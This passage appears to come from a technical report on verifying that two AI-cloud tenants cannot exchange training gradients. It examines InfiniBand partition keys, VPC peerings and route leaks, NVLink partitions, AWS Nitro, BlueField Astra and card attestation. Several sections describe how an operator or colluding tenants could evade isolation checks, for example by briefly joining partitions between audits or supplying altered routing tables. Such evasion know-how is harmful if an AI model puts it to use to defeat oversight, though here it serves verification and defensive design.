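NVIDIA's *RAMP Plugin PKeys REST API* describes a second tool, a UFM plug-in that queries the fabric itself to find which GUIDs hold each partition key. It can also compare the results with UFM's records and list the cards that are missing from a partition or wrongly in it. For A and B, an accurate report would show 512 GUIDs under partition 1 and another 512 under partition 2. If the operator had added the shared key 0x8003, all 1,024 would also appear under partition 3.

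This comes closest to the whole-table report that a verifier needs, but it lists GUIDs without saying whether each is a full or a limited member. It accepts only partition numbers between 0 and 0x7FFF, excluding both ends, so an operator cannot use it to look up the default partition by number. According to NVIDIA's *RAMP Plugin*, it also does not support the virtual ports that clouds use when several tenants share a card. This does not affect A and B, who rent whole servers. The verifier receives its reports, like the checker's, as unsigned text from the operator's own machine.

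### Labels and cryptography

NVIDIA writes in its announcement of the profiles that tenants on a shared fabric are "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". "Logically" is fair, but "cryptographically" contradicts NVIDIA's own security guide, where it describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that are "not involved in cryptographic operations". NVIDIA also explained in its earlier post on InfiniBand security that the keys "don't encrypt data", and presented this as a way to avoid slowing the network.

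The guide is right. A partition key is a label with 32,768 possible values, and every packet carries it unencrypted. NVIDIA may have been thinking of the hash function that generates management keys and the signatures on card firmware, which are cryptographic but don't affect the packets that A's servers send each other.

Partition keys are labels, so they separate tenants only as long as every device checks them against the right table. If the network instead encrypted each tenant's traffic with a secret that only that tenant knew, an operator who joined two partitions would deliver packets that the other tenant could not read. A label also doesn't prove who sent a packet. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses in how RDMA protocols, including InfiniBand's, authenticate packets.

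Encryption would help innocent tenants much more than it would help a verifier, because tenants A and B could share their secrets if they wanted to train together.

### Evidence for a tenant and for a verifier

Oracle's design gives tenant A good reason to think that tenant B cannot reach A's machines. B would have to get past switches it cannot log in to and a subnet manager it cannot impersonate. A can also check some of this itself, because root access lets it read the partition keys on its cards. An unexplained key such as 0x8003 would be grounds for a complaint.

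If the operator added A's partition key to B's cards, A would not see the change, but memory keys would still protect A's data. To read or write a region of another machine's memory by RDMA, a machine needs the memory key for that region, which the owner provides when the two set up a connection. NVIDIA builds this check into the card's silicon, and even an attacker with root access cannot turn it off. B could therefore send packets to A's cards but could not read A's gradients. Memory keys would not stop tenants who want to train together, because they would exchange the keys when setting up their connections.

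A verifier who trusts the operator can use the operator's topology file, its history of which cards held which keys, and its alerts from switches that dropped packets. If A and B had tried to communicate outside their partitions, the alerts might well show it. For the back-end network, these records could largely settle the first four conditions.

A verifier who does not trust the operator cannot rely on these records, but could try to read the tables directly through its own port on the fabric. At the protection level NVIDIA recommends, however, devices answer only requests that include the management key. Operators are unlikely to share that key, because it would also let the verifier rewrite the tables. Management keys also caused a problem for NVIDIA's plug-in for reading partition keys. An early version could not query the fabric when each port had its own key, and NVIDIA had to fix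 it.

The operator could choose a lower protection level, at which devices answer queries without a key but still require one for changes. With the firewall on every tenant's card, this might weaken security only slightly. The verifier would then receive unsigned replies over the operator's network, and could not tell a switch's reply from one the operator had composed on another machine. Signed replies from the cards and switches would solve that problem if they covered the partition tables, though the operator could still add a shared partition key between checks.

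## VLANs, VXLANs and VRFs under NVIDIA's Infra Controller

Partition keys separate tenants only on InfiniBand. AI clouds use Ethernet for the front-end network, and some also use it for the back-end. Operators separate tenants on Ethernet with other labels and separate routing tables. NVIDIA's open-source Infra Controller manages this separation along with the InfiniBand and NVLink partitions. On Ethernet, it gives each tenant one or more virtual private clouds (VPCs), which behave like networks with their own routers.

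The front-end network is slower than the back-end but still fast enough to carry gradients between tenants. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes racks of 72 accelerators in 18 trays, each with 3,200 Gbit/s of back-end and 800 Gbit/s of front-end capacity. At 800 Gbit/s, one tray could send the 140-gigabyte gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model in 1.4 seconds. A verifier who checked only the InfiniBand partitions could therefore miss a usable path between tenants A and B.

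### The path of one packet

A VLAN (virtual local area network) is identified by a 12-bit number in the header of each Ethernet frame, which allows about 4,000 separate networks. Switches deliver a frame only to ports with the same number. VXLAN extends this to about 16.8 million networks by wrapping the tenant's packet in an ordinary IP packet with a 24-bit label, the VXLAN network identifier (VNI). The wrapped packet can cross any routed network. A VRF (virtual routing and forwarding) is a separate routing table on a shared device, so one device can hold a table for tenant A and another for tenant B.

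The Infra Controller keeps these tables on a data processing unit (DPU) in each server, a network card with its own processor that takes its settings from the operator. Suppose the controller has drawn VNI 5001 from the operator's pool for A and 5002 for B, and one of A's servers sends a packet to another of A's servers in a different rack. According to NVIDIA's *VPC Network Virtualization*, the cards keep a separate VRF for every VPC they serve, so the packet travels as follows:

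1. It enters the sending server's DPU through an interface that belongs to A's VPC, and the card looks up the destination in A's VRF.
2. The VRF holds a route to the destination through the DPU in the other server.
3. The sending DPU wraps the packet, labels it 5001 and addresses it to the other DPU.
4. The leaf and spine switches forward it by this outer address.
5. The receiving DPU reads the label, selects its own copy of A's VRF and delivers the packet.

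VLAN numbers matter at most between a server and its own card, because the controller does not extend any tenant's local network across the fabric. The switches need no settings for tenant A or B, and NVIDIA designed the controller not to reconfigure them when tenants come and go. The cards do all the checking, unlike on InfiniBand, where a switch checks every packet's partition key.

The routes in A's VRF come from BGP, a protocol routers use to exchange the addresses they can reach. When one of A's servers starts up, it announces its address to its DPU, which passes the announcement on with a tag called a route target. The tag combines a number for the data centre with A's VNI, for example 65000:5001. Every DPU that serves A imports announcements with this tag into A's VRF. B's DPUs import announcements tagged 65000:5002 and do not import A's.

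The import lists therefore determine who can reach whom. NVIDIA's *Networking Requirements* points out that routing policy depends on the route targets, not the VNI. A verifier would learn very little from proof that A and B have different VNIs, because B's DPUs could keep VNI 5002 and also import 65000:5001.

A's VRF has no specific route to B, but it may have a default route, which sends packets for all unlisted destinations to a gateway and on to the internet. The gateway can reach both tenants, so if one of A's servers addresses a packet to B, the gateway might send it straight back to B. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* calls this "hairpinning". To prevent it, the controller installs null routes, which discard packets to address ranges inside the site. A router uses the most specific route that matches, so a null route for the site's addresses takes precedence over the default route. A separate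 filter on each DPU blocks packets to the management networks.

The controller also guards against mistakes. It keeps a server without a tenant on an administrative network, and a DPU that the controller does not recognise disconnects its server from every network.

### Peerings and leaks

An operator can end the separation between two tenants' VPCs with one request, which contains little more than the VPCs' identifiers. The request creates a "peering" that connects the VPCs in both directions. Tenants can peer their own VPCs, but according to NVIDIA's *Create VPC peering*, only the provider's administrator can peer VPCs that belong to different tenants, so A and B need the operator's help. According to NVIDIA's *Retrieve all VPC peerings*, the administrator can also list every peering between tenants, which gives an honest operator a good record to show.

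The list covers only peerings that still exist, so a verifier who requests it will find no trace of one the operator has just deleted. Deletion can be slow, because each affected DPU has to confirm that it has stopped allowing the connection, and an offline DPU can delay this indefinitely. NVIDIA's *VPC Peering* warns operators against deleting a server's database records to get past the wait, since this "does not prove that its DPU stopped allowing the connection". For the same reason, a verifier should not treat a missing record in the controller's database as proof that the connection is blocked.

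Shared services connect tenants less directly. Tenants often use the same storage system, so operators have to give each one a route to it. Aviz Networks' *VPC Peering*, the manual for a non-NVIDIA controller, lists peering with the common storage network as a typical step in setting up a tenant. NVIDIA recommends "minimal route leaks", which let tenants reach shared services but not each other. A and B could still exchange gradients as files on the shared storage system.

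Leaked routes can also connect the tenants directly. The wrapped packets travel over an ordinary network called the underlay. One setting leaks a tenant's routes into the underlay, and another leaks the underlay's default route into the tenant's VRF. With both settings on for A and B, packets from A could follow the default route into the underlay and reach B through the routes leaked there. Null routes normally stop this because they are more specific than a default route. But if the operator writes a null route that covers all addresses, the two routes are equally specific and the leaked default route takes precedence. NVIDIA tells operators not to combine these settings, but the controller accepts the combination.

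The operator can turn on a setting that lets a tenant's server mark its own routes for leaking into the underlay. A verifier would have to know whether this setting was on, because it would let dishonest tenants change the routing without asking an honest operator.

A routing profile, which the operator writes once and applies to many VPCs, might connect tenants that have no peering. In one of NVIDIA's samples, the profile for external tenants imports and exports the same route target, 11414:50500. The import brings in a default route from the gateway, and the export lets the gateway learn the tenants' addresses. By the ordinary rules of route targets, two tenants with this profile would also import each other's routes unless something else filtered them. The null routes would not prevent this, because a route to a single server is more specific. NVIDIA does not mention this effect, and the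 samples in its *VPC Routing Profiles* leave the import and export lists empty. If A and B both had the profile, a verifier might find no peering between them and still have to rule out a connection through these routes.

### What a verifier would have to see

A and B rent 128 servers with one DPU in each, so a verifier would have to examine 128 DPUs. Each has three routing tables, one for the tenant, one for the administrative network and one for the underlay. That makes 384 tables, compared with 2,048 partition tables on the InfiniBand side. But routing tables are harder to interpret because BGP fills them with routes from other devices, so the verifier would want both the settings and the resulting routes.

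| What the verifier needs | Where it applies | How it could connect A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Route targets that each VRF imports and exports | 128 DPUs | B's VRF imports A's tag |
| Route targets that every VPC at the site imports | 128 DPUs | Both tenants' routes carry a tag on the list |
| Peerings | Controller and 128 DPUs | Each tenant's VRF imports the other's tag |
| Leak settings and null routes | 128 DPUs | Packets cross through the underlay or a gateway |
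| The VPCs that each server belongs to | Every server at the site | A server in two VPCs relays traffic |
| Routes on gateways and switches | The rest of the network | A gateway passes packets between the tenants |

A server can belong to several VPCs at once. Tenant A could own a second VPC, connect a few of its servers to it and have the operator peer it with B's. A's main VPC would still look completely separate. The verifier therefore needs a list of every VPC on the site and every server in each, including those of other tenants.

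The controller does not hold all this information. It does not manage the gateways or switches, and when a tenant cannot reach the internet, NVIDIA refers the operator to the team that runs the rest of the network. For servers without a DPU that it manages, the controller records which VPC each server belongs to. NVIDIA's *Flat VPCs and Zero-DPU Hosts* calls enforcement on these servers "the network operator's responsibility", so the record shows that the operator was supposed to separate the tenants, but not whether it did.

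The evidence is better for servers with a DPU. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations*, software on each DPU fetches its settings from the controller every 30 seconds, applies them and reports back. An honest operator can compare the settings it wanted with the ones its DPUs reported. The comparison is less useful to a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the operator installs the software that writes the reports. Because the interval is so short, an operator could also connect A and B and separate them again within minutes.

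### NVLink partitions and matching boundaries

In the example, NVLink runs only inside each H100 server, so A and B do not share it. In newer racks, NVLink connects all 72 accelerators. If A and B each rented 512 of these accelerators, A would fill seven racks and need eight more from an eighth. An operator that filled racks in order would give the other 64 in that rack to B.

NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* defines a default partition in which all accelerators on the same NVLink network can communicate, so A and B are separated in the eighth rack only if someone configures it. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* explains that a tenant creates a "logical partition", which is only a database entry until the tenant assigns accelerators to it. The Infra Controller then instructs the control software on the rack's NVLink switches to create a real partition. A logical partition can span several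 racks, but accelerators in different racks cannot share memory.

NVIDIA deliberately allows several VPCs to use one logical partition, so a verifier cannot use a list of VPCs to determine who shares NVLink. It has to obtain each accelerator's partition membership.

The controller compares the NVLink partitions with its records every minute or so. To save time, it skips racks whose records have not changed, and by default it fully checks each rack only every ten minutes. If an employee joined A's and B's accelerators directly through the rack's control software, the connection might last ten minutes. Each accelerator can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so the 140-gigabyte gradient would cross in about 0.16 seconds, and ten minutes would allow thousands of exchanges.

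A single crossing point can be enough for joint training. A's accelerators could combine their gradients over InfiniBand and pass the result to B through NVLink in the shared rack. B could then distribute it to its other accelerators over its own InfiniBand partition. The tenants would be training one model even though every partition key and routing table was correct. The boundary between the tenants therefore has to be in the same place on all three networks.

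Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026) describes three independent control systems with no built-in coordination. Changes can reach one network before another, which leaves short periods of incomplete isolation, and the settings in separate management tools can diverge over time. Netris sells software to solve these problems and so has a reason to emphasise them, but NVIDIA's own documentation supports the point. According to NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, when a tenant gives up a server, the Infra Controller waits for the DPUs to move the server to the administrative network, but not for confirmation from every network. If an operator forces the deletion, by default the controller does not wait for the DPUs either. A server that had left A's VPC could therefore remain in one of A's other partitions for a time.

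For servers in use, the controller reports a combined status that is true only if the settings on all three networks match the tenant's configuration. This could alert an honest operator to a mismatch within minutes. However, like the controller's check of partition keys, it compares the network only with the operator's own instructions.

### Port admission on Oracle's Ethernet clusters

Ethernet back-ends need their own tenant separation, which operators can implement in the network cards or in the switches. An older version of NVIDIA's documentation described a plan to run VXLAN in the cards' firmware. Netris' software instead assigns switch ports to each tenant's VXLAN.

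Oracle also relies on the switches, and adds a check before a server can connect. Its Ethernet clusters use 802.1X, a standard under which a switch port carries only login messages until an authentication server accepts the connected device. Oracle says a server has no access to the back-end network before it is accepted. Oracle's control system then configures the port for the server's assigned cluster.

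This helps with the first of the six conditions, a complete account of the hardware. If the operator is honest, nobody can secretly bridge A and B through unlisted servers, because each server would have to log in. Records of those logins could also show a verifier which servers joined and when. InfiniBand has no such login, which is one reason Oracle needs its file of permitted links there.

Admitting a server to the network does not determine which other servers it may communicate with. If Oracle's control system assigned A and B to one cluster, all 128 servers would log in correctly and then train together. A dishonest operator could also turn off the login requirement on a few ports or, since it runs the authentication server, accept unlisted servers.

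### Computing whether any packet can cross

Formal network verification calculates what would happen to every possible packet. Nobody can reliably read 384 routing tables and the gateways' settings by eye, and sending test packets is not much better, since a failed test shows only that one packet did not arrive.

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) describe a way to do this in *Header Space Analysis*. They treat a packet header of L bits as a point in a space of 2^L possible headers. Each network device becomes a function T, which takes a set of headers and returns the set that the device would send on, including any changes it makes to them. To find out what A can send to B, a program starts with H, the set of all headers that A could produce, and applies the function of each device along a path:

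R = Tₙ(… T₂(T₁(H)) …)

The program repeats this for every path and combines the results. If R is empty for all of them, no packet can get from A to B. Otherwise, R contains exactly the packets that can, which would help an operator find the mistake. If A and B had correct null routes and no peering, the set of packets addressed to B would become empty at A's own DPUs. After a peering, packets addressed to B would remain in the set at the end of the path.

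The method is fast because it handles large groups of headers together, using wildcards for bits that make no difference. Kazemian and his co-authors applied it to Stanford University's backbone network, which had 16 routers and more than 757,000 forwarding entries. Their software took 13 seconds to check whether packets could travel between two parts of the network, and under ten minutes to find all the forwarding loops. A cloud is larger and changes more often. *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft engineers dealt with this in Azure by checking each device's forwarding table separately against rules derived from the network's design. The checks can run in parallel and do not require a snapshot of the whole network.

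An honest operator could use such a tool to show convincingly, from many settings, whether there are routes between A and B. It would catch a forgotten peering, a missing null route or a profile that imports too much, but not files exchanged through shared storage, because the network permits A's packets to the storage system and B's packets from it.

The proof also applies only to the tables the operator supplies. As with NVIDIA's checker for InfiniBand, an operator could hide a connection by supplying an altered copy or by leaving out the gateway that provides the connection. The verifier would need each DPU to sign its own routing tables. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends that operators collect signed measurements from DPUs and other processors, but these cover the software a device loads when it starts. They would not reveal a peering created later, which changes the routes but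 not that software.

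## Smart network cards outside the tenant's control: AWS Nitro and BlueField Astra

The DPUs that hold tenants' routing tables under NVIDIA's Infra Controller are also called smart NICs. An ordinary network card takes its settings from the server it sits in, so a tenant who rents the whole server also controls the card. The operator then has to lock individual functions in firmware, as Oracle does on InfiniBand. A smart NIC takes its settings from its own processor, and the operator can keep the tenant out of that processor.

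NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) explains how to set this up on BlueField-3 cards. The server sees a standard network card and has no access to its management functions. The operator manages the card over an out-of-band network, separate from the one tenants use. When the server sends a packet, the card applies the operator's rules before the packet reaches the cable. In the guide's example, the operator puts four servers in two isolated networks, RED and BLUE, then tests that RDMA works inside a network and that no traffic passes between them.

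The guide also requires one root password for the management controllers of all the cards. Anyone who learns it and can reach the out-of-band network could presumably install new software on every card. Although RED's tenants cannot change the boundary with BLUE, the operator can do so from a single location.

### What the Nitro cards control

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its own smart NICs, which are part of its Nitro System. According to AWS (2024), the Nitro System underlies every server launched in its rental service, EC2, since the beginning of 2018.

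AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server as two computers in one case. The tenant's work runs on the main board. The Nitro cards have their own chips and firmware, and they handle everything that enters or leaves the server, including network traffic, storage and the commands that start and stop it. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the AWS systems that manage servers, storage and VPCs. If A and B rented their 128 servers from AWS, neither could use root access to the main board to change which VPC a server belonged to.

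The cards check themselves and then the main board each time a server starts:

1. Permanent code in the Nitro Controller's chip measures the next layer of firmware.
2. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that guards encryption keys, releases the keys for the rest of the software only if the firmware is unchanged. Otherwise, AWS takes the server out of service.
3. The controller checks the firmware on the main board. Meanwhile, another component, the Nitro Security Chip, keeps the main processors switched off.
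4. If everything matches, the Security Chip lets the processors start.

The Security Chip also prevents the main processors from rewriting firmware while the server runs. This matters most on bare-metal servers, where AWS has no software on the main board to block a tenant's attempt.

AWS can replace the cards' control firmware while a tenant's job is running, with almost no effect on the job. The new firmware needs a valid signature, which AWS itself provides. A measurement from the last start might therefore describe firmware that AWS has since replaced, so a verifier would need a new measurement after every update.

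### What AWS employees cannot do

AWS presents Nitro mainly as protection for customers' data against its own staff. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, states that no employee can log in to a host or read a customer's stored data or encrypted network traffic. The article also states that administrative commands cannot reach customer content, always require authorisation and leave a log entry, and that hosts run only tested and signed software, which an automated service deploys. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that AWS has written the limits on operator access into its service terms, so a customer could enforce them as a contract.

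None of the seven statements limits which tenants AWS may connect. AWS could put A and B on one network without breaking any of them, because its staff would not see either tenant's data and the command could be authorised and logged.

The restrictions would still hinder a corrupt employee. An engineer whom A and B had bribed could not log in to a host and alter a card, and would have to send a command that left a record. The restrictions do much less to constrain AWS as a company, because AWS writes and signs the firmware, runs the deployment service and keeps the log. A verifier who suspects the operator therefore has to worry about management's decisions, whereas cloud customers mostly worry about individual insiders.

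AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to check the seven statements. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review. According to Liguori, NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is useful evidence that the design is sound, but a design review cannot show which networks AWS has connected on a particular day.

AWS has also applied formal methods, which use mathematical proof, to the controller's permanent boot code, and has proved that no network message can cause a memory error in the code that reads the controller's incoming commands. A tenant or outside attacker therefore cannot take over the card by sending that code a malformed command. The proof does not cover a well-formed command from AWS to connect A to B.

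A larger proof covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS has proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the operations that start, run and shut it down. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Wilson says it is 330,000 machine-checked lines long. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the proofs and the source code.

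That would be more openness than most operators offer, and a verifier might welcome it as a model for network software. However, the current proof covers memory inside one server, and the engine runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors, which AWS's H100 servers don't use. A similar proof for the VPC software might show that packets cross only where the settings allow, but the verifier would still need to know the settings.

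### What a customer can have attested

Since September 2025, AWS customers have been able to use EC2 instance attestation to check the software on their own servers, including servers with accelerators. According to AWS (2025), the customer first builds a machine image containing all its software and records the image's reference measurements. After starting a server from the image, the customer requests a signed document and compares the measurements in it with the reference measurements.

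AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists what the attestation document covers, including firmware, boot programs, start-up options and the rules about which software may start. Several entries are left for the customer's operating system. No entry covers the server's VPC or the other servers it can reach, so if AWS moved all of B's servers into A's network, every value in the document could stay the same.

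A verifier would also learn very little about AWS's own software from the document. Two entries would normally hold measurements of the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps both constant so that it can update that code without disrupting customers' checks. The Nitro Hypervisor, also AWS software, signs the document.

In Oracle's cloud, NVIDIA vouches for its hardware and Oracle operates it, so a verifier could trust NVIDIA's signature while distrusting Oracle. AWS designs its own card, writes the firmware, signs the evidence and operates the cloud, so a verifier who suspected AWS would have no other company's evidence to rely on. The verifier could not easily query the cards itself either, because according to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components never initiate communication and only respond to commands through a restricted interface, which AWS controls.

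If AWS is honest, instance attestation might help in a different way, by providing evidence about the training software, whatever the network allows. A verifier could approve an image that trains A's model and has no means of exchanging gradients with B, then check that all 64 of A's servers run it. The fingerprint of a single boot program can determine everything the server is able to run, so A could not add a connection to B later without booting a different image. A would have to show the verifier its training code, which many developers would refuse to do.

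### How AWS confines accelerator traffic

AWS carries back-end traffic through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a device that a Nitro card presents to the server. A training program sends its data to the EFA without going through the operating system. On H100 servers, the EFA can also read and write accelerator memory directly. The gradients would never pass through a filter in the tenant's operating system, so the card has to enforce any limit on where they can go.

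According to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, routers cannot forward EFA traffic, and it cannot leave its VPC or its Availability Zone (a group of nearby data centres). If A and B have separate VPCs, they cannot exchange gradients over EFA. This default is stricter than that of NVIDIA's Infra Controller, where a peering or a shared route target can connect two VPCs.

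The limit does not apply to ordinary internet traffic from the same servers. AWS customers can peer their VPCs with each other's without asking AWS staff, so A and B could send gradients that way, though without RDMA. B could also rent its servers through A's account, in A's VPC. EFA would then connect all 1,024 accelerators, and AWS would record one customer instead of two.

Tenants control one of the filters on EFA traffic, the security group, which lists the traffic that a network interface may send and receive. AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance* confirms that customers can change an EFA's security group as they would for any other interface. A verifier should give no weight to a security group that blocks B, because A can replace it at any time.

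Tenants have less freedom with the adapter itself. They cannot move an EFA to another subnet (a section of a VPC) after creating it, and they can attach one only to a stopped server. B could not move its 64 servers into A's VPC for the night without stopping each one, and AWS, if honest, would have a record of it.

AWS can move the boundary much more easily. Until July 2024, EFA traffic could not leave its subnet. AWS then let it travel between all of a customer's subnets in a zone, on existing servers as well as new ones (AWS 2024). The limit is therefore a rule in AWS's own system, which AWS can relax for servers already in use. That change was public, but nothing in today's attestation document would reveal a similar change for A and B alone.

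AWS's newer cards also encrypt traffic between servers, and neither customers nor AWS staff can read the keys. But the cards manage these keys, so two cards configured to connect A and B could presumably encrypt the gradients at one end and decrypt them at the other. The encryption would hide the gradients from anyone watching the cable, including a verifier.

### BlueField Astra

NVIDIA announced a comparable design, BlueField Astra, in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin racks. Cloud operators already used BlueField cards to separate tenants on the front-end network. The back-end network has its own cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs. Software on the server normally configured these cards, and on a bare-metal server that software belongs to the tenant.

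NVIDIA connects a BlueField-4 processor directly to every ConnectX-9 SuperNIC in the same compute tray, the part of a rack that works as one server. A new setting takes the following route:

1. The operator sends it to the BlueField-4 through an out-of-band port.
2. The operator's software on the BlueField-4 processes it.
3. The direct link carries it to the ConnectX-9 cards.
4. The ConnectX-9 hardware applies it to the tenant's packets.

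The tenant's processors play no part in this, and the tenant can use the SuperNICs only to move data. NVIDIA presents this as its first design in which the DPU governs "all network I/O" for a server. The BlueField-4 DPU sets the rules for this traffic but doesn't carry all of it. Gradients between servers still go through the ConnectX-9 cards at full speed.

"All network I/O" here means the front-end and back-end networks. NVLink traffic does not pass through either kind of card, so if A and B shared a rack, the operator would still have to separate them on the NVLink switches.

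NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks had shipped, and the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reported the next day that they were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. It is less clear whether any of these companies uses Astra to separate tenants. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. The release notes for version 3.5.0 of DOCA, the software that BlueField cards run, do not mention Astra, but they came out before the racks shipped, so the omission is weak evidence that Astra was delayed. AWS lists Vera Rubin servers with its own EFA on a new generation of Nitro cards, so AWS probably does not depend on Astra for back-end traffic.

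### Does one control point make attestation easier?

A verifier would have fewer places to check. A's and B's 1,024 accelerators need 256 BlueField-4 processors, one for each tray of four. The same number of H100s on Oracle's InfiniBand fabric would have 2,048 partition tables under a subnet manager, plus a separate system for the front-end network. Because each BlueField-4 configures both networks, the operator is also less likely to move a server on one network and forget to move it on the other.

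Dishonest tenants lose most of their ways to connect partitions when the network card is outside their control. On an Astra tray, the card functions that Oracle had to lock against tenants with root access are on the BlueField-4, which the tenants cannot reach. If the operator is honest and the software has no exploitable flaw, A and B cannot connect their partitions on their own, though they can still use connections that the operator permits, such as shared storage.

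The benefits largely disappear if the operator is dishonest, because the operator writes the policy and much of the software that applies it, and can send a new policy to 256 trays without changing any cables. NVIDIA promises "clearer audit trails", but they are for the cloud provider, which would be the party under suspicion.

Astra even removes a safeguard that innocent tenants have on InfiniBand, where they can read the partition keys on their own cards. NVIDIA designed Astra to hide the operator's network configuration from tenants. This is sensible protection against hostile tenants, but A could no longer discover that the operator had connected it to B.

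The control point is harder to measure than to count, because NVIDIA can publish reference values only for its own firmware. On a BlueField-4, operators also run their own software next to NVIDIA's, and each operator's is different. For a signed measurement of that software to be useful, someone the verifier trusts would have to read the code and confirm that it separates tenants properly, for every new version. Even then, the verifier would know only which program was running. It would also need to know the policy that the program had received and the rules it had written to the ConnectX-9 cards.

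According to NVIDIA's release notes, the older BlueField-3 can now attest whether it is in NIC mode, in which it behaves like an ordinary network card. A card in that mode would not be the barrier the operator had described. NVIDIA says a tenant's server can also now request the card's evidence directly, so an innocent tenant could check the card without relying on the operator to pass on the evidence.

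### A controller that the operator cannot overrule

Neither Nitro nor Astra can reject an instruction from its operator. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) proposes a device that can. Its threat model is an attacker who controls the operator's management software, switches and server operating systems, and who may also tamper with the cables. Like a smart NIC, the proposed "security controller" determines which machines may communicate, but it is a separate machine in the rack rather than a card in each server.

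The design relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that the operator cannot read or alter. An accelerator with its own trusted environment checks access itself and encrypts what it sends. Other accelerators connect only through the controller, which inspects every request to reach them.

A tenant submits a list of the machines it needs and the code each will run. The operator still chooses the machines, but the controller rejects any allocation that would give two tenants overlapping resources. The tenant then receives signed reports on the machines and checks them before it sends any data. The operator cannot reconfigure the machines while the job runs. This addresses the problem of an operator joining two partitions between inspections, which neither Nitro's attestation nor Astra's audit trail solves.

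Dhar and colleagues built prototypes of the main parts and simulated the rest. They measured a slowdown of 0.42 to 8% on AI workloads, regardless of how many machines the data centre had. One controller could support 912 machines at full bandwidth while they ran inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Training usually puts much more traffic on the network, so a controller between H100s without protection of their own might support far fewer. A data centre could install several controllers, since each only has to track the unprotected machines behind it.

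The controller and the machines also need a physical enclosure that detects tampering. Otherwise, the operator could bypass the controller by running a cable from one accelerator to another. The enclosure may be acceptable for a few racks of sensitive work, but it would be a serious nuisance for an operator that replaces failed parts every day in a hall of accelerators.

The design also assumes that tenants want to be separate. It protects A from B and from the operator, and A receives the proof. If A and B wanted to train together, they could submit a single list as one tenant, and the controller would correctly connect all their machines. They could also keep separate lists and pass gradients through their own computers outside the data centre, over the encrypted channels that the controller provides to every tenant. A verifier would need a version that bans connections between A and B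 and doesn't let the tenants or the operator lift the ban. That version would also have to send the verifier signed reports identifying every machine on each side.

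## What network hardware can attest today

NVIDIA's network cards can already sign a report and give it to a verifier. The report shows that the card is genuine and which firmware it runs. NVIDIA publishes lists of everything these reports contain, and no entry names the partition a card belongs to. The 1,024 cards that tenants A and B use could therefore all pass today's check whether they were in one partition or two.

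### How a card reports on itself

The cards use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a component inside a server prove its identity and report its state. NVIDIA supports version 1.1 in its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, in BlueField-3, and in its NVLink 6 switch chip. H100 servers normally contain ConnectX-7 cards, so most of A's and B's reports would come from those.

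A verifier outside the building reaches a card through a small management computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes the exchange for a BlueField card:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC and downloads the card's certificate chain.
2. It sends a 32-byte nonce and the numbers of the entries it wants.
3. The card collects those values and signs them together with the nonce.
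4. The verifier downloads the result and checks the signature against the chain.

The operator runs the BMC but cannot use it to forge a report, because changing any value would invalidate the signature. The operator can still refuse or delay a request. The BMC also records each request in an event log, so the operator can learn exactly when the verifier requests a report.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6. The first three come with the device's firmware image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during manufacturing. The card creates the last two each time it starts. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its private key signs the reports. A card with different firmware therefore has different certificates as well as different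 measurements.

The card keeps this chain in slot 0 and lets customers put their own chains in other slots. A verifier should accept only the chain in slot 0, since a chain from another slot might trace back to the operator instead of NVIDIA.

### The entries and their reference values

NVIDIA gives each entry a number and a type, and indicates whether it publishes a reference value for that entry. According to its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, NVIDIA provides these values through an online service and, for ConnectX cards, also with firmware releases.

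The current list in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* has seven entries. Four are firmware hashes, covering the first boot code, the second boot code, the code that runs afterwards and a manifest of hashes. A fifth hash covers fuses and straps, which are physical settings in the chip, and is the only entry without a reference value. The last two entries are the version of the list and the card's model. NVIDIA plans to add an eighth entry for debug tokens, which unlock a card for engineers, but has not named the firmware release that will include it.

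NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* is longer, with 51 entries, but 31 of them are reserved and empty. The other 20 include firmware hashes, version numbers, the device model and the status of debug tokens. Four of the 20 are hashes of "firmware configuration", two for NVIDIA's settings and two for the equipment maker's.

BlueField-3 has its own processors, and NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* includes a hash of their firmware. NVIDIA lists no entry for the programs that operators run on those processors, although these programs hold the tenants' routing tables. NVIDIA also says that support will come in a future release, but this may be out of date because the online service already has reference values for BlueField-3.

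The list in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, for the switch chip in newer racks, is nearly the same as the one for ConnectX-9.

| Device | Entries in use | Entries with reference values | What the reference values cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | 7 | 6 | Firmware hashes, list version, model |
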